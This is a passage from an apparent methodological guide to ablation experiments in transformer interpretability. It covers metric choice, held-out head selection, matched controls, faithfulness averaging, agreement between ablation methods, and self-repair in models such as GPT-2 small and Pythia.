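GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% of the addition examples, so no ablation can lower its accuracy on addition. Its accuracy on copying can fall, but only if an ablation does enough damage to make another word the model's first choice.

Huang therefore measured log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Its unit is the nat. The averages were −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for addition, which correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. If an ablation lowers the log-probability on a copying example by 0.4 nats, a probability of 44% falls to 29%. The correct word may still be the most probable, in which case accuracy does not change.

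Log-probability has no lower limit, which solves the problem at the floor. But its upper limit is 0, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it barely changes when the model is already confident. For example, if the correct answer's lead over its only rival shrinks from 10 logits to 8, its log-probability falls by only 0.0003. Huang's copying task avoids this because the average probability is well below 1.

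| Metric | Definition | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of the correct answer minus logit of a chosen wrong one | Shows partial effects and ignores components that raise both answers equally | Can rise because the wrong answer became less likely |
| Log-probability | ln p(correct) | Shows partial effects without needing a wrong answer | Saturates near p = 1 |
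| Probability | p(correct) | Easy to read | The effect of a given logit change depends on the starting point |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts with the correct top answer | Describes what the model actually does | Floor, ceiling and threshold effects |
| KL divergence | Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)] over all tokens t, with p from the full model and q from the ablated one | Detects any change in the output | Includes changes irrelevant to the task |

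When the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so apart from the effect of LayerNorm, each one contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, but its effect on probability depends on what the others contribute. In a choice between two answers, adding 2 to the logit difference can raise the probability of one answer from 27% to 73%, or from 98.2% to 99.8%. Logit difference can still mislead if the model prefers the wrong answer, because any damage that pushes it towards random guessing will look like an improvement. The two logits are therefore worth checking separately.

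Probability can also fail to detect components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" in an IOI sentence to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head's original activation at a time and measured the change in the probability of "Mary", the original answer. That probability started at 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Their cut-off for detecting a harmful head was a fall of 0.027, two standard deviations below the mean effect. The negative name mover 11.10 produced a fall of 0.022 and went undetected. Logit difference detected both negative name movers.

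KL divergence also detects such heads, because it measures any departure from the full model's output. But it can fail for numerical reasons. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, got infinite values for Pythia-160M because rounding had turned some tiny probabilities into zeros.

Accuracy is more useful for confirming a circuit than for finding one. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports both a ratio of scores and how often the circuit predicts the same token as the full model, and describes the second measure as closer to actual behaviour.

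Computing several metrics takes little work, but the circuit they all rank higher may still be the worse one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size, checking whether the circuit with the better score on one set of prompts also matched the full model's answers more often on another. Under resampling, KL divergence gave the worse circuit the better score in 3.7% of pairs, probability difference in 5.2% and logit difference in 6.1%. Across all the ablation methods tested, all three metrics gave the worse circuit the better score in 5,809 comparisons on language-model tasks. Some of these reversals are harmless, since a tiny change can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. But in 2,378 of the 5,809, the circuit with the better scores matched the model's answers at least five percentage points less often.

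### Selecting heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another

Huang splits the 200 copying examples in half before measuring anything, using the first 100 only to select the five heads with the largest effects and the other 100 only to evaluate them. If the same examples were used for both, the top five of the 144 heads would appear to matter even if no head had any effect, because chance would make some look more important than others.

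The selected heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so chance had little effect on the selection. Huang tried only one split, though, and both halves come from the same generator, so their agreement is not evidence about other kinds of text.

A study that also uses a score to choose among several circuits needs a third set of prompts, because choosing the best-scoring circuit reintroduces the same bias. Geng and colleagues use separate sets of prompts for discovering, scoring and testing circuits, and another 100 prompts to compute the means for mean ablation.

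### Comparing with matched controls

Ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability on the held-out examples by 0.412 nats on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474. To judge whether this effect is large, Huang computed the same average for 1,000 random sets of five heads. Huang also drew 1,000 sets that excluded the selected heads but matched their layers, with three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11.

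| Heads | Mean effect on held-out copying (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the draws reached 0.412. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of draws and k is the number whose value equals or exceeds that of the selected heads. With k = 0 and B = 1,000, the p-value is about 0.001, the lowest possible for that many draws.

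Matching the layers matters because many later components read the output of early heads, so ablating an early head may do more damage on any task than ablating a later one. The five random orderings in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* match only the number of heads, so they are a weaker control. When components differ in size, controls also need to match their capacity.

Huang's controls needed no extra model runs, because each one averages effects that Huang had already measured head by head. But this means 0.412 nats is the average effect of five separate ablations, and ablating the five heads together could have quite a different effect. For example, in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating four heads in a transformer's first layer one at a time reduced accuracy on the target task by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, a total of 37. Ablating all four together reduced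 it by 69 points, from 84.3% to 15.1%. Ablating a matched set of four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 84.7%.

### Testing for specificity

Heads can beat both controls even if their effect isn't specific to copying. Huang tests for specificity by subtracting a set's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference for the selected heads was 0.139 nats, so ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats, two thirds of their effect on copying. Random sets had an average difference of 0.011 nats, and comparing the selected heads with them gave p = 0.078.

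Huang then reran the experiment with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. Ablating the selected heads again affected copying more than either control did, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Using the same procedure on DistilGPT2, Huang did find a specific effect of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

Addition is also an awkward comparison task because GPT-2 small cannot add. A lower log-probability for the correct sum may therefore reflect something more general than damage to arithmetic, such as a weaker expectation that a number comes next. A task in a similar format that the model performs well would make a better comparison. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* measures general damage more directly, through the model's loss on ordinary text. Ablating its four heads raised the loss from 1.706 to 1.823, and ablating the matched set raised it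 to 1.802. The general damage was similar, but only ablating its four heads destroyed the target behaviour. This is good evidence of specificity, although one matched set can't show how much the results would vary across such sets.

Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (the activation contains the information), intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. The GPT-2 results reach the third level. They support the claim that zeroing one of these heads lowers the model's log-probability on this copying task by much more, on average, than zeroing a typical head. Claims that the heads are specialised for copying, or about what they compute, would need further evidence.

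Continuing a repeated sequence is the standard task for induction heads, yet none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit is among Huang's top five. Perhaps those heads can compensate for one another, so ablating one has little effect, while many later components depend on the heads in layer 0. Because Huang used only zero ablation, the experiment also could not rule out that part of the effect comes from the unnatural activations it produces.

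### When an average hides an unfaithful circuit

Testing a whole circuit requires the same care about metrics. Suppose a researcher measures the logit difference on four prompts, first for the full model and then with everything outside the circuit ablated.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | −2 | 7 |
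| Average | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness compares the two averages, so here the gap is 0 and, by this measure, the circuit recovers 100% of the model's performance. But the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit on half the prompts, and its typical error is larger than the logit difference it is supposed to reproduce. The averages hide these errors because the overshoots and undershoots cancel out. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by taking the absolute or squared gap on each prompt before averaging. In the example, the mean absolute gap is 5.5.

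The real IOI circuit behaves similarly. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging also gives a substantially higher figure than averaging first and then dividing, as Wang and colleagues do. *The Validation Gap* (2025) divides on each prompt first and accepts a circuit if the average is between 99% and 101%. A circuit can meet this condition because its errors cancel out.

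Wu and colleagues consider the spread between prompts largely benign. A ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. If the full model's logit difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is 2.1, the circuit scores 2,100%, although the gap of 2 logits is smaller than any in the table. In their experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst ratios came from prompts on which the full model showed little of the behaviour, and the raw gaps on those prompts tended to be small. Small denominators also affect scores for whole sets of prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 125 of 817 faithfulness scores fall outside 0 to 1, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49.

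Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the results over all prompts before dividing. This removes the absurd percentages, but it lets errors cancel, so the circuit in the table would still score 100%. Measuring the absolute gap in logits on each prompt avoids both problems.

Small denominators also can't explain the results in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which used KL divergence, a metric with no such ratio. The paper combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 prompts that supplied the replacement activations. The divergence between circuit and model averaged 5.15 nats but ranged from 0.03 to 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become active in those sentences. A circuit for comparing years did better, with a worst divergence of 5.31 nats,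 and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

They recommend reporting the maximum and high percentiles along with the mean, and they calculate how many prompts this requires. With 1,282 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

Averaged scores can also mislead researchers about which components a circuit needs. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván imagine a model in which node A performs the task alone, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. Zero-ablating either constant node ruins the output, so by Wang and colleagues' definition both are necessary and the three-node circuit is minimal. But removing both changes nothing, so the circuit is no longer minimal if the researcher treats the pair as a single node. Niels and Iván conclude that minimality tests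 should remove groups of nodes as well as single ones. Mean ablation would also show that the constant nodes are unnecessary, because it leaves constant outputs unchanged.

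## Checking whether different ablation methods agree

As Niels and Iván's constant nodes show, a component can look necessary under one ablation method and irrelevant under another. A researcher who has used only one method can't tell how much the result depends on the choice of method. They can check by repeating the experiment with other methods and measuring how much the results differ. Researchers disagree about what to conclude when the results do differ.

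### Measuring agreement

Suppose a researcher ablates five heads with three methods and ranks them by effect, with rank 1 for the largest.

| Head | Zero | Mean | Resample | Variance of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.56 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.22 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.22 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings. With d for the difference between a head's two ranks, n for the number of heads and no ties,

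ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. In the table, ρ is 0.9 between mean ablation and resampling, 0.7 between zero and mean ablation, and 0.4 between zero ablation and resampling. With 144 heads, the ρ of two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a ρ of 0.2 would be statistically significant but still poor agreement.

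The variance in the last column is what Mechanistic Validity calls the misalignment score:

Misalign(c) = variance of rank(c) across methods

Unlike a correlation, the score shows which component is responsible for a disagreement. Head Q matters much more under zero ablation than under the other two methods, so its output may be mostly constant. If four methods ranked 144 heads at random, the expected score would be about 1,300, or a typical deviation of 36 places.

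Both measures are sensitive to heads that hardly matter. Most heads have little effect on any one task, and their order is close to random. A head ranked 60th, 90th, 75th and 95th by the four methods has a score of 188, even though it is unimportant by all four. It is better to compute the score only for heads that at least one method ranks near the top.

Jaccard overlap compares the selected sets and ignores the order within them:

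J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the table, the top two heads are P and Q under zero ablation and P and R under mean ablation, so the overlap is 1/3. By chance, two random sets of k heads out of n share k²/n heads on average, which gives an overlap of about k/(2n − k). The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Two random sets of that size share an average of 4.7 heads out of 47.3 distinct ones, an overlap of 0.10. They share nine or more heads, an overlap of at least 0.21, only about 2% of the time. But if both methods choose only from the last six layers, which contain 72 heads, the overlap expected by chance rises to 0.22.

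For a whole circuit, the simplest measure of agreement is the range of faithfulness scores, which is the highest score under any method minus the lowest. If a circuit scores 0.87 with mean ablation, 0.70 with resampling and 0.45 with zero ablation, the range is 0.42. Adding a method can widen the range but never narrow it, so the range is hard to interpret without the list of methods.

The range is calculated for one fixed circuit, while Jaccard overlap usually compares the circuits that each method selects separately. A circuit can score well under every method even if each method would have selected a different one. Researchers should also run one method twice with new random draws. If two runs of resampling overlap by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.6 between resampling and mean ablation is about as high as can be expected.

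### Six choices in an ablation experiment

The dispute began in 2024 with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, in which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders identified six choices involved in any ablation test of a circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features |
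| Type of component | Nodes, edges or branches |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Remove the normal signal, or restore it |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement |

Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. To ablate an edge, a researcher changes one term in the sum that the later component reads. A branch is a complete path from input to output. Causal scrubbing works with branches, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

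The direction and the set together determine what result counts as success. A clean prompt is an ordinary example of the task, and a corrupted prompt is a similar example with a crucial detail changed, such as the names.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Performance collapses |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's clean activations | Performance returns |
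| Clean | Ablate the complement | Performance survives |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement's clean activations | Performance stays low |

Restoring the circuit and ablating its complement both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but ablating the complement is stricter. When a researcher restores clean activations in a corrupted run, the clean signal can spread through connections outside the circuit. Ablating every edge in the complement blocks those routes.

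### Results for three circuits

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating heads. This leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time.

| Change to the IOI test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher |
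| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first | Higher than for sentences that name the indirect object first |

With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%, so on a typical prompt the isolated circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. This is a problem for Wang and colleagues' hypothesis because this version of the test best matches the circuit they described. Miller and colleagues say that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made the original team much less confident and might have led them to include different connections. Later summaries that mention only a fall below 50%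 leave out the changes that raised the score.

The docstring circuit belongs to a small attention-only model with four layers. Given a Python function and a partly written description of its parameters, the model has to supply the next parameter's name. The original researchers tested the circuit by resampling heads and counting correct answers. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, mean ablation gave much better scores than resampling. They conclude that resampling edges would have made the original team trust the circuit less, and that mean-ablating edges might have made them trust it more. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions also changed the scores considerably, and the low scores suggest that the circuit performs important computation at other positions.

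The largest contrast came from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gives roughly the 33% expected by chance. Resampling the whole model gives 0%, because the replacement always comes from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which adds evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but did far better under mean ablation. This does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the whole mechanism.

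These results show that the choice of ablation method can change a score from good to bad. They don't show which score is right, because nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model.

### A test with a known circuit

Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know exactly what each part does. Miller and colleagues used it to examine why ablation methods disagree. One of their compiled models computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

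One edge in this model runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses this edge only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling the edge replaces the position information with an identical copy, and the output does not change. Zero ablation removes this information, and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

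The paper that introduced ACDC had used this model to test three algorithms for finding circuits. It counted as correct the edges that the model needs under zero ablation, but all three algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, and none recovered the supposedly correct circuit in full. Miller and colleagues instead counted the edges that the model needs under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges rather than nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second one that reverses its input.

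In this case both methods give correct answers, and a person who has read the program can predict which edge they will disagree about, so the disagreement is not a measurement error. A benchmark can therefore mark a good search algorithm as bad if the benchmark's answer key comes from a different ablation method than the algorithm uses.

### Later comparisons

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) found that three ablation methods agreed completely. When given 16 examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, Gemma-2 9B added an extra one 86% of the time, answering 7 to 3+3, for instance. The researchers identified six attention heads that supply the extra one, and replaced their outputs with zero, with their mean output over standard addition prompts, or with their output on a matching standard addition prompt. All three methods reduced off-by-one answers to 0% and raised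 standard answers to 100%.

This is good evidence that the heads matter. It also answers the common objection that zero ablation creates unnatural activations that disrupt the model more generally, because such disruption would probably have caused mistakes in ordinary addition too. But the experiment is a weak test of whether the methods agree on the size of the effect, because every score was at the floor or the ceiling. One method could have shifted the logits twice as much as another without changing any of the percentages. Comparing the logit difference between 6 and 7 under each method would be more informative.

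In *Thinking Sparks!*, the choice of ablation method affected whether two groups of heads looked different. In a pilot experiment on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the researchers mean-ablated five heads that had emerged with reasoning training and, separately, five heads from the base model's circuit. Each ablation lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, from about 60 to about 50. The researchers decided that mean ablation did not discriminate well between the groups, partly because the prompts were too varied to offer a natural reference set, and switched to zero ablation.

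| Benchmark | No ablation | Reasoning heads zeroed | Base-model heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| GPQA | 18.6 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| AMC | 66.2 | 59.0 | 53.0 |

Zero ablation separates the groups, but not consistently in the expected direction. Zeroing the reasoning heads did more damage on the two AIME competitions, while zeroing the base-model heads did more on AMC and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison with the pilot is also imperfect because the main experiment ablated between about five and ten heads. Still, when researchers choose a method because another one showed no difference, they should report both results, as this team did, so that readers know the difference depends on the method.

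Another way to test stability is to keep a set of heads fixed and change only the replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) did this in Pythia-410M. Each prompt gave the model 200 symbols, each B or C, and a choice between two words. Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changed the logit difference between the words, and the researchers looked for up to 12 heads responsible for that change. They scored each set of heads on removal and recovery. The removal score is 1 if ablating the heads abolishes the effect of the count, and the recovery score is 1 if inserting the heads' activations from the other count reproduces the effect exactly. The search stopped early if a set reached 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery.

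They then tested the fixed sets with eight combinations of ablation and patching.

| Order of symbols | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The heads had a substantial effect under every combination, but the lowest removal score was below 0.85 in all four orders. Whether the result is stable therefore depends on whether the claim is that the heads matter or that they account for at least 85% of the effect. The eight combinations also compare only three methods (zero, mean and resampling ablation), because the removal score depends only on the ablation and five of the combinations use zero ablation.

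The selected set varies somewhat even when the method stays the same. When Li and colleagues repeated their search on different random sequences, the lowest overlap between two selected sets was 5/9, or 0.56. If two ablation methods selected sets with an overlap of 0.56 on those sequences, that would not be evidence that the methods disagree.

The most thorough comparison of rankings comes from outside language models. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows the real brain. Flyvis has 604 types of connection, few enough to ablate each one separately, and the study did this in ten trained versions of the model. Repeated measurements gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.98, so random variation explains little of the results below.

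Dhawan compared the 20 most important connections for the main behaviour, detecting the direction of a moving pattern, under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation. On average, 6.6 connections were in the top 20 under all three methods. Three random sets of 20 would share about 0.02 on average. The observed overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, but about two thirds of each top 20 depends on the method.

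Even two versions of mean ablation differed. One computed the mean from the film clip used for the test, and the other from different clips. They shared 16.1 of their top 20 connections on average, an overlap of about 0.67, and their full rankings had a correlation of 0.785. The choice of ablation method mattered much more when Dhawan looked for whole circuits. A circuit passed if it reproduced the full model's response on at least six of eight clips. When the connections outside the circuit were set to zero, a greedy search found no passing circuit of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models. When they were set to the mean from the test clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 circuits contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The others could not have been processing what the model saw, so the information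 must have come from the replacement values, which were computed from the test clip.

The study also shows that apparent agreement depends heavily on the measure used. Researchers often estimate ablation effects from gradients because this is faster than running every ablation. Across all 604 connections, estimates designed for zero ablation had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the measured effects of mean ablation, compared with 0.872 for estimates designed for mean ablation. Yet the mismatched estimates still ranked a top-20 connection above a randomly chosen other connection 93% of the time, against 97% for the matched ones. They could therefore be used to find important connections, even though they were nearly useless for ranking the full set.

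### Changing the strength of the intervention

A researcher can also keep the method the same and vary its strength. Mechanistic Validity proposes adding Gaussian noise to a component at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the standard deviation of its activations, and measuring

effect(σ) = LD(clean) − LD(with noise at σ)

where LD is the logit difference. According to the guide, a smooth curve that keeps rising satisfies Woodward's invariance criterion, while a threshold or a reversal suggests that the causal relation is fragile or confounded.

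Two invented mechanisms show why the shape of the curve is hard to interpret. In both, the component's activations have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and the effect is the probability that the noise causes a wrong answer. In the step mechanism, the activation on the current prompt is 2, and the model answers correctly whenever the activation is above 0. In the band mechanism, the activation on the current prompt is 0, and a later component blocks the correct answer whenever it receives a value between 1 and 3.

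| Noise (σ) | Share of variance that is still signal | Effect, step mechanism | Effect, band mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The effect in the band mechanism rises and then falls as the noise gets stronger, because strong noise often carries the activation past the band. There is no confounding, since the noise is independent of the prompt and affects the answer only through the component, so an ordinary mechanism can produce a reversal. The step mechanism has a sharp threshold, but its curve rises steadily because averaging over random noise smooths the threshold out. A smooth curve therefore does not rule out an abrupt mechanism.

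A smooth curve doesn't rule out confounding. If a misplaced hook adds noise to several heads at once, the damage will probably still increase with the amount of noise, and the curve will look as smooth as it would for a single head. Checking which activations the code changes would rule out this error.

The curve does help show where a relation holds, since the relation may be invariant over only a limited range, like the spring's. With noise at four standard deviations, a component's activation is typically about four times as far from its mean as usual. A reversal at that strength may involve pathways that ordinary inputs never activate, so a reversal at half a standard deviation is better evidence of how the network normally operates.

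Before interpreting a reversal, the researcher should average over enough noise draws to be sure it is real. The researcher can then replace the noise with fixed values, moving the activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another. If the output switches at about the same point for many pairs of prompts, and that point lies within the natural range, the threshold is probably part of the mechanism.

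### Whether the methods have to agree

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation method and the metric. They write that "the ablation partly determines the task." A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next should use zero ablation. Mean ablation over similar sentences is appropriate if the circuit only has to choose the right name once the context calls for one. Different methods may therefore find different circuits without either result being evidence against the other.

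This fits Woodward's account, in which a causal effect is always relative to a contrast, and it explains the result in the compiled network. But it can also excuse any disagreement. A researcher could try four methods, keep the one with the highest score, and afterwards describe the task as whatever that method tests. Some disagreements also have nothing to do with the task. When replacement values leak information about the test clip, as they did in flyvis, the small circuits that result are mistakes rather than solutions to a different task.

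When two methods disagree, it is reasonable to expect the researcher to say what information one removes and the other keeps, and to test that explanation. If a head matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the usual explanation is that the model needs the head's constant output. To test this, the researcher can compute the mean over a broader set of inputs, such as ordinary text, so that it no longer contains the supposed constant information. If the head still doesn't matter, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the effect of zero ablation may come from an unnatural activation.

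Mechanistic Validity instead treats agreement as evidence that a conclusion is robust. It recommends caution when methods disagree, but acknowledges that the misalignment score cannot show which method is correct. However, methods may agree because they share a mistake. Suppose each of three methods wrongly identifies a component as important 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only 0.8% of the time. If half of each method's errors come from a fault that all three share, this rises to about 10%, and adding a fourth method with the same fault would hardly reduce it.

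Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling usually use the same hook, prompts and metric, and act on the same kind of component. If the hook is in the wrong place, all of them will measure the wrong thing. The rest of the network also has the same opportunity to compensate under each method. Mean ablation and resampling are especially close because they normally draw on the same reference inputs and preserve the same constant information, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and zero ablation. The misalignment score varies only the replacement value, which is one of the six choices that Miller and colleagues identify. The largest change they found in the IOI score came from a different choice, ablating edges instead of heads.

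A researcher who accepts that the ablation defines the task should above all report the exact procedure: the six choices, the reference inputs and the metric. The claim should also match the procedure. Mean ablation over IOI-like sentences can support the claim "these heads choose between the two names, given that a name comes next", but "these heads perform indirect object identification" is broader. The researcher should choose the method before seeing the scores, and explain the choice.

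A researcher who treats agreement as evidence should report the result for every method tried, including those with poor scores, and say which assumptions the methods share. The lowest faithfulness score is more informative than the average, because a high score under one method can raise the average and hide a failure under another. When comparing rankings, the researcher should also report the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated runs of one method. The researcher can then limit the claim to the components that every method selects. For motion detection in flyvis, these would be the six or seven connections in the shared core. The other connections in each top 20 would be listed under the method that selected them.

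## Detecting compensation by the rest of the network

Suppose a small network computes A OR B, so it outputs 1 whenever component A or component B is on. On an input where both are on, ablating either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still on. Only ablating both changes it to 0. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Every replacement value that turns a component off will lead to the same wrong conclusion, so comparing ablation methods can't reveal the mistake.

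Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with two children who each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, its breaking does not depend on either throw individually. Components in a real network are rarely all-or-nothing, but saturation can have much the same effect. For example, if two neurons each add 4 to the input of a logistic function, its output is 0.9997. Ablating one neuron lowers the output to 0.982, and ablating both lowers it to 0.5.

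In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. The breaking still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Mueller treats the backup heads in the IOI circuit as a case of preemption. As of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with the same effect in these models usually add to each other, so removing one makes a measurable difference.

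Interventionist accounts of causation handle both cases by holding other variables fixed. In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward counts X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while variables off a given path from X to Y are fixed at some value. In the OR network, fixing B at 0 makes the output depend entirely on A. When Suzy's rock arrives first, it is enough to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed the bottle. A researcher can apply these solutions to a network by ablating two components together, or by ablating one while freezing others at the outputs they had before the ablation.

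### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

The eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 behaved in four different ways before the name movers were ablated. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly copied the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The team guessed that compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them.

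*The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, reported compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The researchers ablated whole layers on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays the same. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

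For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. Without compensation, the total effect should be at least as large, because an ablation can also deprive later layers of information they need. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

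Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for individual heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

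Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. But it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, in which case ablating a helpful head raised the correct logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single explanation was unlikely and described two mechanisms.

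One is the rescaling by LayerNorm, which usually amplifies the other components' contributions after an ablation. With S for the number by which the final LayerNorm divides the residual stream before the ablation, and S′ for the number afterwards,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the LayerNorm scaling factor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the network appears to have compensated for more than half of the lost contribution, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. How often the scaling factor shrinks depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the factor shrank 100% of the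 time under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling.

The other mechanism involves neurons that partly cancel what earlier components have written. If a head adds 1 to a logit, and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons account for much of this cancellation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensate vary from prompt to prompt, so a researcher cannot freeze the same set in every experiment.

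### Conditional co-ablation

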